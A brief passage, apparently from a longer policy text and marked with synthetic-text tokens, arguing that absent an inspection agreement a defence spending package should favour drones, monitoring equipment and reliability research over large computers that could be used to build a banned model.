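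If the two governments could not agree on inspections, a president would do better to leave large computers out of the spending package. Drones, monitoring equipment and reliability research would give the armed forces less than they wanted, but would be much harder to use to build a banned model.
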